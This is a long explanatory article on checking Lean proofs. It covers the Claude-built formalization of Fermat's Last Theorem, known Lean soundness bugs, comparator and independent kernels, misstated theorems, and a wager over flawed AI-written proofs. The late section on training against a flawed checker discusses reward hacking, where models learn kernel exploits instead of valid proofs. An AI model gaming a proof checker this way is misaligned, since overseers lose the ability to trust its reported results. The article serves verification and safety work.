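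Lean would never accept a proof of a false statement unless Lean had a bug, but this way of working meant that agents could spend days building on one before anyone noticed that it had no proof. Other agents therefore usually checked each statement before work on it began. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma after arguing that a particular case was fine, and another agent found the counterexample by calculating that case.

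The proof's code is split into an unusually large number of mostly short files. Ullrich (2026), one of Lean's developers, counted 60,475 modules (separate Lean files) on top of mathlib's 8,312. Their median length was 63 lines, against 186 in mathlib. He thinks this is probably because the Prove2Me platform gives each interesting theorem its own file and keeps statements separate from proofs. Two files for each of 29,511 theorems would account for almost all the modules. The mean length is higher, at about 220 lines, because more than 900 files exceed mathlib's 1,500-line limit.

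### How Anthropic checked the proof

A "proved" mark on Prove2Me was not enough to establish the theorem, because Lean had checked each proof separately, using only the statements of the results that proof relied on. Errors could remain in how the proofs fit together. For example, two theorems might each rely on the other, or a proof might establish something slightly different from the statement that the next theorem used. Claude seems to have understood this. About 25 minutes after the last step, it told the project's readers that the honest description was still "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check".

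Anthropic says the team also recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform the next morning, and a day later built the whole collection as a single Lean project. Lean could then follow every dependency from the final theorem to the axioms. The build stops with an error unless the theorem depends on exactly `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`, so a `sorry` anywhere in the chain would stop it. The build then uses the new theorem to prove mathlib's statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, which people had written beforehand.

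Anthropic next ran two outside tools on the files it was about to release. One, comparator, takes a "challenge" file, a "solution" file, the names of the theorems to compare and a list of permitted axioms, according to Reservoir, Lean's catalogue of software packages. Anthropic's challenge file imported only mathlib. Comparator confirmed that the solution proved exactly the statement in that file, with no extra axioms, and ran the entire proof through Lean's kernel again. The other tool, nanoda, accepted every declaration. Anthropic had modified nanoda to make it faster, and says that the changes, which it has published, do not affect the rules for accepting a proof.

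The project moved from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 before its release, which required changes to 7,620 of the 29,511 proof files. Of the changed files, 5,672 needed individual repairs. Trail of Bits found its string bug in every stable version up to 4.33.1, so the genuine proof was developed and checked on versions of Lean that would also have accepted the false one.

### Buzzard's compilation

Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the proof before the announcement. He was at a music festival with poor reception and thought the first email was from a crank. When he later tried to compile the code, he used a sandbox, an isolated environment, because AI-generated code could in theory delete his files. His machine quickly ran out of memory.

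As he recounts on Xena, he told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the work until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory. The code compiled there, and he successfully ran comparator on it. Compilation took nearly 20 times as long as mathlib's. According to Claude's notes, a complete build takes just under six hours on a machine of that size.

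Buzzard was a good person to ask because he knows both the mathematics and Lean, and he had no obvious reason to be generous to a company that had just overtaken his own project. His check was not completely independent, since he used Anthropic's hardware, and he does not mention running nanoda. The code is public, so a sceptic with a similar machine can repeat the whole test, but few individuals have one and most readers will have to trust someone who does.

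Buzzard did not expect the check to change anyone's mind about the theorem. He was already 99.9% sure that the published proof was right, and he says most number theorists were completely sure. He thinks the work shows how much mathematics an AI system can now formalize, but adds "essentially nothing" to what we know about the mathematics itself.

### Asher's comparison with the papers

Lean checks whether the final statement follows from the axioms, but not whether a theorem that Claude named after Ribet or Mazur is the one in their papers. Justin Asher looked into whether the theorems match and published his results two days after the announcement.

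He used AI agents in two passes. For each part of a paper that he selected, one agent compared the statements and constructions with the Lean source and listed the matches and differences. A second agent then checked the list against both the paper and the code, challenging apparent mismatches and looking for Lean definitions the first had overlooked. This second pass led to corrections.

Asher found that the proof follows the same broad strategy as the published one, but many intermediate results take a different form. Some cover only Frey curves, where the paper covers a wider class. Others use different definitions, such as for "modular".

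Darmon, Diamond and Taylor define a modular elliptic curve geometrically. One of their equivalent conditions is that there is a non-constant map to the curve from a standard object called a modular curve. Claude's definition compares two lists of numbers. A standard example (which is not from Asher) is the curve y² + y = x³ − x². If one works with remainders on division by 2, four pairs (x, y) satisfy the equation, and there is one extra point "at infinity", which makes five. The number attached to the prime 2 is 2 + 1 − 5 = −2. For the prime 3 there are again five points, which gives 3 + 1 − 5 = −1. The matching modular form begins

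q − 2q² − q³ + 2q⁴ + q⁵ + …

and its coefficients at q² and q³ are −2 and −1. Under Claude's definition, a curve is modular if some form of the right kind agrees with it in this way at every prime, apart from a few exceptional ones.

Mathematicians know that the two definitions are equivalent, but Asher's agents did not find a proof of this in the Lean files. He reports a similar difference one step later. In the paper, the Frey curve's representation is the same as one that comes from a modular form, whereas the Lean definition requires only that the corresponding numbers agree modulo p, in a suitably extended sense. The agents did not find a formal link between these two statements either.

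None of the differences he investigated was a mathematical error, in the papers or in Lean. This is modest evidence, since the agents examined only selected results and could have misread some of them. But the truth of the final theorem does not depend on the comparison. If Claude had defined "modular" too weakly for the argument to work, a later step would have had no valid proof, and Lean would have rejected any attempt to prove it. The word "modular" doesn't appear in the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, so an unusual definition cannot change what the statement means.

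The differences matter to anyone who wants to use the intermediate theorems. For example, these files do not contain Ribet's theorem for other curves. According to the project's documentation, none of its restricted versions should be cited as a formalization of the general theorem.

### The two proofs side by side

| | Trail of Bits' false proof | Anthropic's proof |
|---|---|---|
| Length | A few lines | About 13 million lines, plus mathlib |
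| Axioms | The three standard ones and one from native evaluation | The three standard ones |
| What the blue check marks show | The kernel accepted the derivation, which uses a false axiom | The kernel accepted the derivation |
| What a reader can inspect | Everything | The statement, the axiom list and any chosen part of the proof |

The check marks would look the same beside both theorems. The axiom list tells them apart.

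The false proof is also much easier to read than the genuine one, which would take about five months to read at one line per second, day and night. Claude bluntly criticized the quality of the genuine proof's code in an assessment that Anthropic published. The team removed all comments from the files before release because the agents' notes mixed mathematics with bookkeeping. About two in five theorem statements inside the proof files repeat one from another file word for word, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files.

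Readers can browse the proof on web pages supplied by Anthropic, which Buzzard found easier than opening the files in Lean. Anthropic also supplies a guide to how strong a version of each famous theorem Claude proved. A reader who doubts a step can look it up and follow what it depends on. But confidence in the whole proof has to come from the short statement at the top, the axiom list and the programs that checked everything in between.

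### Why the string bug is harmless here

The string bug leads to a contradiction only when native evaluation records the compiled code's wrong answer as an axiom. If any of the 533,000 supporting lemmas had used native evaluation, the extra axiom would have appeared in the list of axioms that the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem depends on. Anthropic's build would then have failed, and comparator would have rejected the proof.

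Much of Lean is a compiled Lean program, so the faulty function could have run while Lean was processing Claude's files. Incorrect text might then have corrupted an error message or misled a tactic, but the kernel would still have checked the resulting proof. nanoda is written in Rust and does not use Lean's string functions.

An error in the kernel can let through an invalid step without adding an axiom. Lean 4.30 still had the bug behind the false Collatz disproof. The developers fixed that bug in 4.33.0, along with the errors from OpenAI's first audit. They fixed three more errors in 4.33.1, four days after Claude finished. Anthropic gives the later version only as 4.33, which could mean 4.33.0 or 4.33.1.

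If it was 4.33.0, the nanoda run helps rule out two of those three errors. But nanoda also had the third, the faulty test for whether a value is a proof, so its acceptance of the proof adds little assurance there unless Anthropic's copy of nanoda already included a fix.

Claude's proof is very unlikely to depend on this error. The known exploit needs a deliberately constructed input, and nobody has reported finding one in the proof's files. It is still conceivable, because an agent stuck on a hard lemma has a reason to try anything Lean will accept. The result would not look suspicious, since mathematicians already accept the theorem. Rechecking the proof with a repaired kernel would show whether it depends on any of the errors now known. A separate checker can do this from an exported copy of the finished proof, without anyone having to repair thousands of source files again for a newer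 Lean.

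## Which checks catch which errors

Rechecking a proof with several kernels is the last and most demanding step that Lean's developers recommend. The Lean Language Reference lists the steps in order: looking for the blue check marks, printing the axioms, replaying the proof with a tool called lean4checker, and finally running comparator. How many of these steps a reader needs depends on who or what wrote the proof.

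### Honest and malicious proofs

The manual calls a proof attempt honest if the goal is to create a valid proof. Honest work can contain mistakes, including bugs in tactics and other metaprograms, but not code that clearly serves only to get round the system. The manual's example of such code is `debug.skipKernelTC`, an option that skips the kernel's check. Malicious code is written to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the system.

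Under these definitions, AI-generated proofs and programs count as malicious until somebody has reviewed them, even if the user only asked for a proof of a lemma. The label indicates what precautions to take and doesn't imply bad motives. A person who cannot prove a lemma usually gives up or writes `sorry`, whereas a model trained to get files past Lean may exploit a bug that nobody meant it to look for. The Collatz disproof and the errors found with OpenAI's models show that current systems can do this. A person who reads the code can see whether it does anything strange, but nobody can do that for 13 million lines.

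The manual recommends comparator whenever there is a chance that a proof is malicious, which by its own definition includes any AI-written proof too long for a person to read. This is broader than its statement that comparator should be necessary only in high-risk situations, such as proof marketplaces, competitions with large rewards and "unaligned AI".

### Check marks, axioms and lean4checker

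The blue check marks guard against an unfinished proof, a `sorry` in the theorem itself, accidental bugs in tactics, and Lean still checking the proof in the background. Running `lake build` (Lake is Lean's build tool) on the file without errors or warnings gives the same assurance. Either way, the reader assumes that every imported library was written honestly, states its theorems correctly and uses no unsound axioms. The marks don't detect a `sorry` in an earlier lemma, and they didn't detect the false axiom in Trail of Bits' proof.

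Printing the axioms closes both of those gaps, but the reader still has to trust that the author is honest. A metaprogram can use Lean's low-level functions to add a theorem that the kernel has never checked. Such a theorem needs no axiom, so the printed list can show nothing suspicious.

lean4checker deals with that trick. It reads the declarations and proofs that Lean has saved in `.olean` files and sends them through the kernel again. This exposes theorems that bypassed the kernel the first time, and also honest bugs in the way Lean keeps track of what the kernel has accepted, for example when it processes several proofs at once. With the `--fresh` flag the tool replays everything, including the imports. Without it, a user can check a few modules and take the others as correct, which is faster. The Lean Language Reference suggests running lean4checker automatically whenever a project changes,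 partly as a deterrent against simple attacks.

lean4checker's replay uses the official kernel, so an error in that kernel can give the same wrong result twice. The tool also does not validate the format of the `.olean` files, which an attacker could deliberately corrupt. The most serious weakness arises before lean4checker starts, because building a Lean project runs its metaprograms, which can do anything an ordinary program can. If one of them takes over the computer, later checks on that computer provide little assurance.

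### How comparator works

In a discussion in May 2025, in Colboubrani's thread on Lean's forum, Jason Rute described a checker that people could feel reasonably safe using on AI-generated proofs, proof bounties and gigantic libraries. If a bad proof got past it, he wanted the developers to treat the failure like a kernel bug, even if the fault was technically somewhere else. Comparator now has that role. It works in five steps:

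1. Someone the reader trusts writes a challenge file. It contains the statement of each theorem, with `sorry` where the proof should be.
2. The other party, who may be hostile, supplies a solution file with the same theorems and their proofs.
3. Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox, so that malicious code in it cannot reach the rest of the machine.
4. It exports the finished proof as plain data.
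5. Outside the sandbox, it compares the statements, checks the axioms against a list that the user has approved, and passes the exported proof to one or more kernels.

The comparison covers every definition that the statements use, directly or indirectly. Lean lets authors change notation, so a solution could contain a line that looks exactly like Fermat's Last Theorem but uses the plus sign to mean something else. Comparator would find that the two statements differ once both are in Lean's core language.

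Exporting the proof separates the attacker's code from the kernel. The metaprograms are confined to the sandbox and finish running before the kernel checks the exported proof. According to The Lean Language Reference, this separation is why Patrick Hulin's free-variable bug did not affect comparator.

In July, comparator still depended on separately installed programs. Reservoir lists `landrun` and `lean4export` as requirements and nanoda as an option. Users now run comparator through Lake as `lake comparator`. According to the manual, they should add the flag `--paranoid` for anything that might be malicious, so that several independently written kernels check the proof. Even then, the check is reliable only if Lean's logic is sound, the sandbox holds, comparator's code is correct, no single bug affects all the kernels, and the challenge file states the right theorem.

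### What "verified" covers in each kernel

Lean now comes with five kernels. Two of them, the official one and nanoda, have no proof of correctness. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* explains that nanoda is useful because it is independent of the official kernel and lets users choose which axioms to accept.

lean4lean has the opposite strengths. Mario Carneiro derived it directly from the official kernel's C++ code, and Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that it probably shares some of that kernel's bugs and "is not really an independent implementation", to paraphrase only slightly. Its value lies in the effort to prove it correct. Because the two programs are so similar, proving things about lean4lean is also a way to find mistakes in the official kernel. The proof is partial, although de Moura expected in October that it would be finished within a few months.

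con-leche has a complete proof of consistency. More exactly, Claude and Joachim Breitner have proved that any collection of definitions and theorems that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. A model here is an interpretation in which each type becomes a set and each accepted theorem comes out true. In such an interpretation `False` has no elements, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of it. Taken literally, this also means that con-leche has to refuse the Trail of Bits proof, since a contradictory axiom has no model.

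The guarantee depends on the consistency of the set theory used for the model. The official Lean kernel checked the proof, so an error in the kernel could in principle have let through a faulty argument about con-leche. The proof covers con-leche's source code but not the Lean compiler and runtime that the program depends on.

con-ron addresses the compiler and runtime. Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that the translation follows con-leche's checking algorithm. A proof that passes both kernels has therefore gone through the same algorithm on two unrelated compilers. De Moura thinks it very unlikely that both contain the same bug. The pair offers less protection against a mistake in the consistency proof itself, because both kernels depend on it.

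People can run all of these on their own projects with `lake check --paranoid`. Plain `lake check` uses only the official kernel, without the software that normally surrounds it. Both commands run in a sandbox unless the user turns it off with `--inadvisably-no-sandbox`.

The size of Lean libraries is becoming an obstacle to external checking. Mathlib has about 2.5 million lines of Lean, and its export in the Kernel Arena's tests is 5.9 GB. According to de Moura, one existing project has more than 50 million lines, and people are proposing libraries of over a billion. At mathlib's ratio, a billion lines would produce an export of more than two terabytes. De Moura says the present approach does not scale that far, and that external checkers will need a more compact file format and a way to check only what has changed.

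### The Kernel Arena

In January, Breitner opened a forum discussion of the Arena (*Lean Kernel Arena*, 2026). It proved useful on the first day, when James Hanson noticed that nanoda was accepting "theorems" whose type was not a statement. nanoda now rejects them.

By late November the Lean Kernel Arena listed 36 entries, including kernels in COBOL, in Solidity and in the typesetting language TeX. Each runs on 97 invalid proofs that it should reject, 150 valid ones that it should accept, and 30 odd cases where either answer is acceptable. The ranking puts wrongly accepted proofs first, since these are the dangerous mistakes. Nine entries had accepted at least one invalid proof. None of the five kernels that come with Lean had:

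| Kernel | Language | What the proof about it covers | Invalid proofs rejected (of 97) | Valid proofs accepted (of 150) | Computing time for mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official (4.35.0) | C++ | No proof | 97 | 150 | 33.7 minutes |
| nanoda | Rust | No proof | 97 | 148 | 16.0 minutes |
| lean4lean | Lean | Part of the kernel | 97 | 143 | 40.3 minutes |
| con-leche | Lean | Everything it accepts has a model | 94 | 144 | 17.0 minutes |
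| con-ron | Rust | It follows con-leche's algorithm | 94 | 144 | 9.6 minutes |

(The times come from counts of processor instructions, so they ignore the gain from running several threads. With eight threads, con-leche gets through mathlib in about 100 seconds.)

Any marks that nanoda, con-leche and con-ron lost were for tests they declined or failed to finish, not for wrong answers. lean4lean wrongly rejected seven valid proofs, including a large one about the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations. A disagreement between kernels therefore calls for investigation but does not show that the proof is invalid.

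A perfect score on the invalid proofs is weaker evidence than it looks, because the suite contains only tricks somebody has already thought of. For example, the test for the Collatz error was added after Ramana Kumar had used that error.

### Six errors compared

The next table shows which of the current tools would catch each error as it existed before the developers fixed it. For the extra kernels, it gives results for the versions from that time.

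| Error | Where the fault lay | Does the axiom list show it? | Does comparator stop it with only the official kernel? | Does a second kernel stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String slicing | Compiled string function | Yes | Yes, unless the user permits the extra axiom | Only by refusing the axiom |
| `Array.foldl` | Compiled array function | Yes | Yes | Yes, because it cannot run the compiled code |
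| Collatz | Official kernel, nested types | No | No | Up-to-date nanoda: yes. Week-old nanoda: no. lean4lean: no |
| #14806 | Official kernel, stored equality results | Unknown | Unknown | nanoda: yes. lean4lean: unknown |
| #14807 | Official kernel, test for proofs | Unknown | Unknown | nanoda: no. lean4lean: probably |
| #14838 | Runtime, reference counter | Unknown | Unknown | nanoda: yes. lean4lean: unknown |

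The two errors in compiled code differ in the last column because of the change in Lean 4.29.0. When cmlsharp reported the array bug, the kernel had to call compiled code to complete such a proof, which an external checker could not do. In the published string proof, native evaluation had already added an ordinary-looking axiom. An external kernel can check the reasoning from that axiom but cannot test whether the axiom is true. The new arrangement makes axiom lists easier to read, but it also makes the list of permitted axioms more important.

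Most of the unknown entries are probably "no". All three August errors let someone prove `False` through a fault in or beneath the kernel, which should not require an extra axiom. The Lean Language Reference reports nanoda's results on the false proofs for #14806 and #14807. Because nanoda works on exported proofs, both must have survived the export, so comparator would have given the official kernel much the same data. The answer is less certain for #14806, where the kernel's result depended on the order of its earlier comparisons, and for the reference counter error, which needed a machine with plenty of free memory. The release notes for 4.34.0 do not state whether comparator was affected, although the Lean Language Reference does for each of the July bugs.

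No check in the table catches every error. The axiom list exposes the errors in compiled code but not the Collatz error. A second kernel is most useful for errors that the axiom list doesn't expose, but the choice of kernel matters, since nanoda and lean4lean each missed a different error.

Using all three programs would not necessarily have been enough in July. Judging by de Moura's account of the Collatz bug, someone who ran them on 25 July with a slightly old copy of nanoda would quite possibly have seen all three accept a false proof.

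The proof of the Riemann hypothesis announced on 20 November, which mathematicians had sought since 1859, received nearly the whole sequence of checks within a day. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, lists the results, which he obtained with the help of Claude Code:

- All 175,187 modules compiled without errors.
- The five main theorems depended on only the three standard axioms.
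- The official kernel accepted every module again on replay.
- nanoda and con-leche accepted the full exported proof, and lean4lean accepted every compiled module.
- con-leche's separate comparison mode found that all five statements matched the challenge.

Sutherland also compared 8,322 mathlib files with the official copies, byte for byte. A tampered library could change what the theorem means without changing the wording of its statement, and a kernel would not detect this. Comparator was still running when he last updated the page that evening. The proof used Lean 4.33.1, which fixes the Collatz error but not the string bug. Like Anthropic's proof, it has no `_native` axiom, so it cannot have used the string bug.

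### A wrong statement

No kernel can tell which statement the author meant to prove. Kevin Buzzard's post on Xena about claims that Lean has checked a theorem includes a definition that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. Slightly rearranged, it is:

```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ n a b c : ℕ, n > 2 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

This names a statement without proving it. The symbol `∀` means "for all" and the arrow means "implies", so the statement is that for all natural numbers n, a, b and c, if n is greater than 2, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. Lean compiles the definition without errors.

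But 0 is a natural number in Lean. If a = b = c = 0 and n = 3, then n > 2 holds and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Ruling out the case where all three numbers are 0 would not fix it, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³. The usual theorem avoids both problems by requiring positive numbers.

This mistake is fairly safe because a false statement has no valid proof. An author who tried to prove the statement would get stuck and presumably discover why. Any Lean file that proved it would have to contain a false axiom or exploit a bug.

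A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. Suppose an author adds the right positivity conditions but mistakenly also requires n to be less than 3. No whole number is greater than 2 and less than 3, so the theorem is trivially true and can be proved in a few lines. The check marks appear, the axiom list is clean and all five kernels correctly accept the proof. Comparator accepts it too if the challenge file contains the same mistake. Only a person who reads the statement, or another program that compares it with the intended theorem, can find the mistake.

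Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, and Buzzard expects any mathematician who knows Lean to see what is wrong with his version. Other theorems have statements that are much harder to check. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions not yet in mathlib. Axiom Math recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. About 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what its statement means, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully.

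He argues that the best evidence for the Axiom statement is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is good evidence that the definitions didn't leave out a group on the list, because an omission would make the classification false and there would be no proof to find. It is weaker evidence that the definitions aren't too broad, since a list that lets in too many groups makes the theorem easier to prove. For readers who suspect that custom notation is misleading, The Lean Language Reference notes that some external checkers can print a statement in a raw form that the author's notation cannot alter.

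Sometimes a paper's Lean code does not include its main theorem. In October OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code by Buzzard's count. In about 38 of those, the code does not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard stresses that OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw the paper and a successful Lean check could still easily conclude that Lean had verified the main result.

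He recommends asking four questions about any Lean project, particularly an AI-generated one. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* put the same four to the 26 Lean files behind its own web pages:

1. Does the Lean statement say what the paper or web page says?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the proof use only the axioms that it is supposed to use?
4. Does a second kernel agree?

Comparator can settle the last three questions in a single run, and also the first if someone has already written a trustworthy statement to compare with. Compiling the code can be the hardest part, as Buzzard found with Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

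The last question revealed no problems in Artificial Wasteland, because six kernels accepted all 26 files. The current version of Lean could no longer compile two of them, and eight theorems in the others now listed `Classical.choice` among their axioms, which the web pages had not mentioned. For example, a theorem about even numbers used two axioms in Lean 4.35.0 and three in 4.36.0, although the file was the same. The newer version had found a different proof of a routine fact about equality. The change is harmless, but a published axiom list should name the version of Lean that produced it.

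Asking the first question uncovered the most errors. Thirteen statements on the web pages were stronger than what the Lean files proved, and they have since been corrected.

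## The dispute over how far to trust a Lean check

Ilunga ended Trail of Bits' post about the string bug by predicting that machine-checked proofs will increasingly bring "an unprecedented level of trust" to mathematics and critical software, though he wrote that lean4lean and other alternative kernels need more work. Paulson doubts that extra kernels are the right remedy, and some critics of AI-written mathematics doubt that machine checking produces the kind of trust mathematicians need.

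### One proof, several checkers

De Moura argued for independent checking in a March 2026 post, *Who Watches the Provers?*. His argument relies on Lean storing each finished proof as an expression in its core language (a proof term or proof object), which any number of separately written kernels can check.

Checking a proof with several kernels would let through far fewer false proofs if the kernels' mistakes were unrelated. For example, if three kernels each wrongly accepted one false proof in a thousand, all three would accept only one in a billion. But the errors of 2026 were not unrelated. The official kernel and nanoda had the same faulty test for whether a value is a proof (#14807), and the Collatz disproof exploited a different mistake in each. An attacker keeps looking for a false proof that every kernel accepts, rather than picking one at random.

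Using more kernels still makes an attack harder, though nobody can say by how much. It doesn't protect against the string bug, because the false step there was an axiom.

### Lean's logic and Lean's software

Thomas Hales, who led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, cares most about the consistency of mathematics and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". In his October post, he considers Lean's reliability by examining its logic.

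In 1901 Bertrand Russell considered the set of all sets that are not elements of themselves. If this set is an element of itself, then it isn't, and if it isn't, then it is. Within the decade, mathematicians found two ways to avoid this contradiction. Ernst Zermelo's axioms restrict which sets exist, and Russell's type theory makes the paradoxical expression a grammatical error. Lean uses a descendant of type theory called the calculus of inductive constructions.

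For mathematicians used to sets, Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner. It shows how to encode standard set theory in this calculus, and how to encode one dialect of the calculus in set theory with some additional, very large infinite sets. Like Carneiro's consistency proof, this gives anyone who trusts the enlarged set theory good reason to trust the logic.

The soundness bugs of 2026 were all in the software, so they don't undermine this argument, which can't rule out such bugs. In #14613, for example, the kernel's code misapplied a sound rule about type levels.

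Terence Tao published Hales's post on his blog, and the Chinese news site Huxiu covered it in *陶哲轩在“害怕”什么？* ("What is Terence Tao 'afraid' of?", 2026). According to the article, both men are concerned about whether the whole chain of checking deserves trust, and whether people will still understand why a proof works when AI systems both write and check it.

The amount of code makes these questions more pressing. Hales mentions a project to formalize all known mathematics. Its founder, Jared Lichtman, asks people to imagine the next trillion lines of code. At its speed on mathlib, the official kernel would need about 26 years of computing time to check that many, though thousands of processors could share the work. A person reading one line per second would need about 32,000 years, so people would have to rely on the checkers for most of that code.

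### Paulson's case for a smaller kernel

Paulson prefers an approach that doesn't store proofs. Robin Milner worked it out about half a century ago and designed a programming language, ML, to support it. In ML, a programmer can declare an abstract type, whose values only certain functions can create. Isabelle and a related proof assistant, HOL Light, make "theorem" such a type, and the functions that create theorems are the rules of logic. One function takes the theorems "A implies B" and "A" and returns the theorem "B". Even a long, buggy tactic can produce a theorem only by calling these functions, so the system doesn't need to keep the proof for a later check.

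Paulson adds that the systems that put the most into their kernels also store proofs, and concludes that storing proofs goes with less soundness. He recommends HOL Light, which has a 676-line kernel, or HOL4 to anyone mainly concerned with soundness, and calls Candle, the verified version of HOL Light, "the ultimate". He concedes that Isabelle has had more bugs than HOL Light or HOL4.

He is persuasive about the size of the kernel, but less so about stored proofs. Metamath, another proof assistant, stores complete proofs and still has an extremely simple checker.

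Stored proofs also help against hostile code. Milner's design relies on the programming language to protect the abstract type, but code that can alter the computer's memory can bypass that protection. With a stored proof, comparator can run the kernel in a separate process, a separation de Moura calls "one of the main advantages of proof terms". A very small kernel is probably worth more than a stored proof for work among colleagues, but being able to check a proof somewhere else matters a great deal when it comes from a stranger or an AI system.

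Paulson knew of no soundness error that an independent checker had caught after a kernel missed it, but the public list of critical bugs in Coq, the proof assistant now called Rocq, includes at least one candidate. Enrico Tassi ran Coq's separate checker, coqchk, on a large mathematical library and found that Coq was failing to save some restrictions on type levels, an error he fixed in March 2014. The developers noted that someone could exploit it by mistake. Paulson might not count coqchk as independent, since it has shared several of the main program's bugs, but it did not share this one.

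### Comparing bug counts

The copy of the list that came with Coq 8.20 goes back to version 8.0. It has 49 critical bugs that the developers had fixed, 6 that they had not, and one more that they thought nobody could exploit. The fixed bugs resemble Lean's, at least loosely:

| Part of Coq | Fixed bugs | A similar error in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating and comparing expressions | 19 | The string and array bugs |
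| Type levels | 7 | #14613 |
| Basic typing rules | 6 | The Collatz bug |
| Conflicts with axioms in the library | 6 | None among the cases above |
| Modules | 5 | #14609 |
| Built-in projections | 3 | #14807 |
| Side effects, unsafe settings and saved files | 3 | The incomplete axiom lists before Lean 4.23.0 |

The largest group includes errors in Coq's own fast evaluation. In one, Coq translated names into the programming language OCaml in a way that could give two different things the same name, so it treated True and False as identical. Two of the unfixed bugs make Coq's equivalent of `#print axioms` leave out some unsafe settings, but coqchk rejects the resulting file in both cases.

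Paulson thinks Isabelle has had "definitely far fewer" bugs than certain other systems. But a bug count also depends on how many people use a program, how many read its code, and how carefully its developers keep records, so it doesn't settle whether Lean and Rocq are less reliable than HOL Light. In an online discussion of Isabelle's errors, one user reported finding soundness bugs in a couple of Metamath's main checkers. These programs do little more than move symbols around, but hardly anyone had studied them closely.

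Another participant replied that HOL Light and Isabelle are among the oldest and most widely used proof assistants, so their low counts should be treated as evidence. Amazon, for instance, has used Isabelle for a 260,000-line proof about the software that separates customers' programs on its servers. Low counts after such use are good evidence about errors that people run into during ordinary work, but weaker evidence about errors that only show up when somebody tries to break the kernel, which is how most of Lean's 2026 bugs were found. A fair comparison would give the same AI models the same amount of time on each system. Lean isn't the only system with recent trouble. OSV's *CVE-2026-72714* (2026) records that a soundness bug in Rocq got a CVE number on 24 August, four days after the date on the record for Lean's Collatz bug.

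Bug counts also exclude mistakes that happen when the software works as designed. In January Paulson wrote about errors in Isabelle, including one case in which a student unknowingly handed in work that was almost entirely wrong. Isabelle can continue past a proof that is still running, on the assumption that it will succeed. The student's proof was stuck, and the later work depended on it. The only sign was some purple shading on the screen. In Lean, a `sorry` in an earlier lemma can mislead a user in much the same way.

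### Training a model against a flawed checker

Max and Thomas, who made the $256 bet, also want to warn AI companies that training models on Lean could encourage reward hacking. In this training, called reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem and becomes more likely to repeat whatever Lean accepted. No person has to mark the attempts, but an exploit that Lean accepts earns the same reward as a valid proof.

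On a hard problem, most of the rewarded attempts may be exploits. Suppose a model finds a valid proof in one attempt out of 10,000 and an exploit in one out of 1,000. Ten out of every eleven rewarded attempts are then exploits. If the statement to be proved is false, every rewarded attempt is an exploit. A model that has learned to prove False through a faulty kernel can also collect the reward on every other problem, whereas a faulty test for one programming exercise lets it cheat only on that exercise.

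Max and Thomas fear that a model trained to beat both Lean's kernel and a company's monitoring systems could probably fool many people too. They still want companies to train models to verify things formally, because several proposals for making AI safe depend on it. Lean's creator, de Moura, shares their concern. His slides, *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, call the kernel's soundness "essential for AI safety" because reinforcement learning agents "will exploit every shortcut". They also list several companies with AI systems that write Lean proofs, including Harmonic, Axiom, DeepSeek and Mistral.

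No public evidence yet shows that a model has learned a kernel exploit in this way, despite Max's suspicion about the bugs OpenAI reported. The closest thing to evidence is the unnecessary native evaluation that GasStationManager found in AI-written proofs, which suggests that models learn to use whatever their checker allows.

Companies can reduce the risk by checking proofs with several kernels and rejecting any axiom beyond the standard three. They could also mix in statements they know are false. If Lean accepts a proof of one of these, the company has found a bug and should stop rewarding proofs that exploit it.

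### The $256 wager

Max and Thomas published their bet in September 2026. Max wins if all of this happens within a year:

- Someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator.
- At least two experienced Lean programmers spend some time examining it and discussing it on Lean's public chat forum.
- It still takes at least 48 hours for anyone to discover that the proof is flawed, either because its statement is subtly wrong or because it exploits a subtle bug or vulnerability in Lean.

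The loser gives the money to the winner's charity. Max chose the Bail Project, and Thomas chose the National Immigrant Justice Center.

Max has about eight years' experience with formal methods (the use of mathematical proof to check software), though not much with Lean. He has also worked in computer security, where he learned that nobody can guarantee a system is secure. He argues that investors' money will push AI companies to train models on tasks a computer can mark, that proving theorems is the best such task, and that reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat. He thinks cheating is close to inevitable. He is less certain whether it will get past a fairly quick expert review, but he thinks it will because models are improving so fast.

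Thomas agrees with most of this, but he thinks a false proof is hard to disguise once people become suspicious. Investigators can keep writing new tests as metaprograms, and a proof that looks normal in one test will probably look odd in another. Many tricks also need distinctive operations, so a text search can sometimes find them. Finally, he argues that because Lean is finite, a more capable model doesn't get more places in it to hide things, and that Lean's users collectively understand almost all of those places.

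The Collatz disproof supports Thomas, since reviewers spotted a cheat that, according to The Lean Language Reference, could get past comparator. But it was an easy case, because the disproof claimed to settle a famous open problem, which gave people good reason to be suspicious, and its author does not seem to have tried hard to hide the trick. A bad lemma in a 13-million-line proof of a theorem that everyone already believes would be much harder to find in two days. Thomas himself considers a small exploit in a very large proof "a completely different story".

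Max's best chance of winning the bet may be a theorem whose formal statement is wrong, which counts under the terms and which no improvement to the kernel can prevent. Thomas admits he has not analysed this possibility in much depth. A subtle error in a long set of definitions, like those behind Axiom Math's classification of finite simple groups, could be enough for Max to win. Both men recommend treating new definitions with as much suspicion as new axioms.

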